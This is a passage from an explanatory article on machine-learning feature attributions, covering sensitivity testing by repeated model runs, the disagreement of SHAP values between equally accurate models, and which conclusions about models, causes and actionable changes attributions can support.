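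The image experiments tested single pixels, which have little effect alone and are not what people usually look at in a heatmap. They don't show whether scores for whole regions predict the effect of changing those regions.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it with repeated runs of the model. For the loan applicant, a single run with an income of $55,000 would show whether the score is 65 or 55.

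A question about a range of changes takes more runs. Suppose the user wants to know whether any increase of up to δ in a feature changes the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L per unit. If a response exists, n random tests find it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For a change of 1% in the output, a range of 5% and L = 1, the fraction is 0.4, so the probability of detecting a response in five runs is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. There are no false positives, because the output of an insensitive model doesn't change.

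The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the chance that one random test detects the response is about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, so Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a small network, but testing hundreds of pixels this way would not be. Answering a more specific question, such as whether removing the whole watermark changes the diagnosis, takes only one run, although the answer again depends on what replaces the watermark.

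Tree outputs can jump, so the formula doesn't apply to them. But a tree ensemble has a finite number of thresholds for each feature, so running it once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, with the other features held fixed, gives its complete response to that feature.

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only one model. The models a company chooses between usually agree on many cases but not on every possible input, unlike trees that compute the same function. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP values of five such models on 24 datasets. The models were three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression, with average accuracies from 79.2% to 82.7%. The comparison covers the cases where all five predicted the same class, about 68% of the total.

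In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The top three features differed in at least one place for 76.8% of pairs.

The differences can change the explanations people receive for predictions about them. For defendants whom both models labelled high-risk, the main reason given was prior convictions with XGBoost and age with logistic regression. In census data on income, the top features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. Someone checking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign in the logistic regression's attributions but not in XGBoost's.

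The finding is plausible, but the study probably overstates the effect of the model type. The models predicted the same class but not necessarily the same score, so one model might give a defendant a 51% risk and another model 99%. SHAP values explain the score, so they should differ when the scores do. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the explanation methods. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both model types on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

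Another experiment compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds and found a correlation of 1.000. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so changing the seed probably produced the same model each time. Neural networks, which do vary with the seed, had an average correlation of 0.552 with each other, only slightly above the 0.509 between neural networks and trees.

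*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no attribution method can be faithful to each model, stable across models and still rank every pair of features. Of two equally good models, one may rely more on the first of two correlated features and the other more on the second, so a faithful ranking must differ between the models. Averaging attributions over many models makes them more stable but leaves the correlated features tied.

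This is a reason not to read the attribution as a fact about the data or the person. The attribution can still explain a particular model, since models that work differently should have different explanations.

### From a score to a conclusion

People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from attributions, and each needs different evidence. The example of the patient with fever and cough shows how much these conclusions can differ. Replacing the value for cough with "no" gives cough an occlusion score of 80.

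**How the model responds to a change.** The score correctly predicts that the output falls from 80 to 0 if someone changes the patient's cough to "no", which is the change that the method tested. It doesn't predict the effect of other values or of several changes at once. Predicting the model's response from a Shapley value or path contribution requires further knowledge about the model, such as that it is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. Model D is a counterexample to this inference, because income has an attribution of 0 but every small change in income changes the output.

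Attributions don't show what causes the outcome in the world. The score of 80 for coughing, for example, doesn't mean that coughing makes the patient ill. The model may use the cough as a sign of an infection, and another equally accurate model may use a blood test instead. A faithful attribution can suggest a cause worth investigating, but more runs of the model can't confirm it, because they only give information about the model.

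**What a person should change.** Cough medicine might lower the patient's score to 0 without treating the infection. For a loan applicant, the score itself matters, so knowing how the model responds to a change is more useful. The applicant needs to know whether a realistic change would lead to approval, and such a change often affects several features. For example, a better-paid job raises income but also resets the years with the current employer to zero. The lender can test this by running the model on the whole changed application. An attribution can help decide which changes to try first, but the applicant needs the result of that run, which holds only while the lender keeps using the same model.
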